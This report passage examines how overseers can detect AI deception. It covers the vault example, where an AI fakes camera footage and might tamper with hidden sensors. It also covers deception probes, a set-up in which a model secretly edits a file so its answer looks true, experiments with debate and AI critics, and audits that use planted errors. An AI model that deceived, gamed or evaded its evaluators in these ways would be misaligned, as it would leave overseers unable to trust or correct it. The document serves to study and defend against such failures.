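In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its overseers judge its work from camera footage. The AI can keep the diamond safe, or it can let a thief take it and put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the picture is good enough, the footage is the same in both cases, so the overseers' d′ is 0 and they reward theft and protection equally. Watching more carefully doesn't help, because the footage doesn't contain the evidence they need.

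The AI may still have that evidence, because it needs to predict what its actions will do. Overseers could therefore train a second system, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on easy cases where they already know the answer. But the reporter could learn to answer either by translating what the AI has represented about the vault or by predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. Both methods give the same answers in every case the overseers can check, and differ only when the footage is misleading.

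One proposal is to add more sensors and keep some out of the AI's reach. This makes deception harder, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way to affect those too. Other proposals change the reporter's training, for example by penalising complicated reporters or inconsistent answers. They work only if translating the AI's knowledge is simpler or more consistent than predicting human opinion, which is not guaranteed. Another proposal is to look for unusual activity inside the AI when the footage looks normal. Some researchers think the example is too pessimistic, because a system that learns to answer easy questions truthfully may also answer hard ones truthfully. The report deliberately sought a method that would work even if truthfulness did not carry over in this way.

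Wen's group ran a small test of a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe of this kind had almost perfectly recognised faulty programs from a model that its developers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. The group's probe also worked on that model, but it did little better than guessing on the models the group had trained for approval. Those models' internal activity may have contained no sign that their answers were wrong. If so, no probe could have found one, and we could learn little from the failure about a system whose internal activity does contain such a sign.

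Less extreme versions of the problem can occur without a vault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a set-up in which a model earns a high reward if it gives the answer a user wants and secretly changes a file to make that answer appear true. A meeting assistant could create a similar problem by accident. If it writes both the transcript and the summary, and leaves the objection about testing out of both, a reader who compares them will find that they agree. She would need the audio recording or a colleague's notes to discover the omission.

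### AI critics and debate

Evaluators who lack the time or knowledge to find an error might do better if another AI pointed it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws with its help. Evaluators with the critic also found planted flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

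These figures count hits but not false alarms. The critic produced a criticism even for a perfect summary, so evaluators also had to recognise baseless objections. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could recognise some flaws they could not explain. If so, evaluators would face the same difficulty as the vault's overseers.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments with short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, however, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than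 a single adviser when the debaters had a text the judge could not see.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with people who already held beliefs about the topic. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 conversations with a single adviser.

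The results for the single adviser show how often people could tell good advice from bad:

| Judge's first opinion | Ended up agreeing with a correct adviser | Ended up agreeing with a wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the adviser | 90% | 81% |
| Disagreed with the adviser | 75% | 51% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a wrong adviser argued against it. Among judges who started with the wrong answer and had an adviser who supported it, only 19% corrected it. Overall, judges rejected 37% of wrong advisers and 16% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. This is close to the d′ of customers detecting the persuasive bookshop, although the judges could question the adviser and had been asked to find the truth.

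Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people and less familiar topics in science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. But only about 90 people judged these debates, so a final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Some of the rise may also have come from unsure people who guessed wrong the first time and right the second.

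The experiment also bears on several of AISI's questions about systematic human error, including whether developers should pool raters' judgments, weight them by confidence, or let raters discuss their answers first. Voting weighted by confidence worked best, raising groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate made no difference. Only 28% of judgments had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. A developer who used only these confident judgments would gain accuracy but lose most of the data, probably including the hardest cases.

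Debate can also reward skilful presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs argue about who was guilty in short detective stories. The 369 judges saw the debates but not the stories. In most debates, one side used logical fallacies, jargon, extra length, or repeated emphasis on early information. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

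After giving their verdicts, 30% of judges correctly named the side with the trick and 11% identified the type of trick. Judges who correctly named that side had chosen it less often than other judges (48% against 63%). Recognising the trick may have protected them, but people who had already decided against one side may also have been readier to call it biased. Speaking order had a larger effect than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers could partly cancel out the advantage of speaking first by showing each debate in both orders to different judges.

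Liu's group kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But a model trained for months to win debates might find more effective tricks.

Replacing human judges with AI would not clearly solve the problem. Rahman's AI judges were more accurate than people (78.5% against 70.1%) when given human-like backgrounds and beliefs, but in Carro's experiments debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. Wu found that a typical AI judge abandoned its earlier preference about 91% of the time under explicit social pressure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that an AI critic helped an AI judge only if the critic was better at classifying answers and the judge checked the critic's points. Some judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. People may well do the same,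 and AISI asks how often raters ignore an AI assistant or follow it blindly.

### Giving evaluators the source

The judges in the debate experiments had to choose between arguments about evidence they could not examine. When a source exists, it is usually better to start by giving evaluators direct access to it. In Irons's experiment, people with the full article caught far more wrong answers than those who had only an AI's explanation. The source also needs to be independent of the system under review, so someone checking a meeting summary would need the recording rather than a transcript from the same assistant.

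Giving evaluators the source text helps little if they don't have time to read it. Wen's evaluators had the text and still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers on reading questions. AISI asks whether giving raters more time would improve training enough to justify collecting fewer ratings. As a compromise, most raters could work quickly while others check a random sample of the answers thoroughly against the sources. If the quick ratings often disagree with the thorough ones, the developer will know not to rely on the quick ones.

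### Random audits and planted errors

Even careful checkers need a large sample. If a fraction p of outputs contain a distortion and checkers catch a fraction c of the distorted outputs they see, the chance of catching at least one in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, they need the following number of checks:

| Share of outputs with a distortion | Checkers catch every one | Checkers catch half | Checkers catch a fifth |
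|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

A company needs to know what share of distortions its checkers catch before it can interpret a clean result. If they check 149 outputs and find nothing, the company might conclude that distortion is probably rarer than 2%. But if they catch only a fifth of distortions, they would find nothing 55% of the time even if 2% of outputs were distorted.

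A company can estimate how many distortions its checkers miss by planting errors. Suppose it secretly adds 50 distorted summaries to the checkers' work and they catch ten. Their catch rate is about 20%, though with so few tests it could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. If the same checkers find four real distortions in 1,000 summaries, the true number is probably nearer 20 than four. The company should also count how often checkers flag summaries that it knows to be faithful. If they wrongly flag 5%, an audit of 748 summaries with a 2% distortion rate would produce about 37 false alarms and catch about three real distortions, so someone would have to compare every flagged summary with its source.

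The estimate depends on which errors the company plants. Checkers who find every wrong date may still miss a reported decision that nobody made, so the planted errors should include omissions, slanted selection and unwarranted agreement. The company also needs to update them regularly, because Wen's trained models made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators usually look for. It must remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the summaries or uses the ratings for training.

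Checking outputs one at a time would still miss a slant like the one in the twelve weekly meetings, where each omission was defensible on its own. Auditors can catch this by recording what each summary left out and which side the omission favoured, then comparing the totals. They should choose the outputs at random instead of waiting for complaints.

User satisfaction should not count as evidence of accuracy in any of these checks, as the high ratings for sycophantic chatbots and the user trials of GPT-4o showed. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because an accurate assistant doesn't help if people don't want to use it. A developer can measure both by auditing a random sample of the answers that users have rated. If training raises satisfaction but not accuracy, the result matches the pattern that Wen's group reported, and the developer should not treat the higher ratings as progress.
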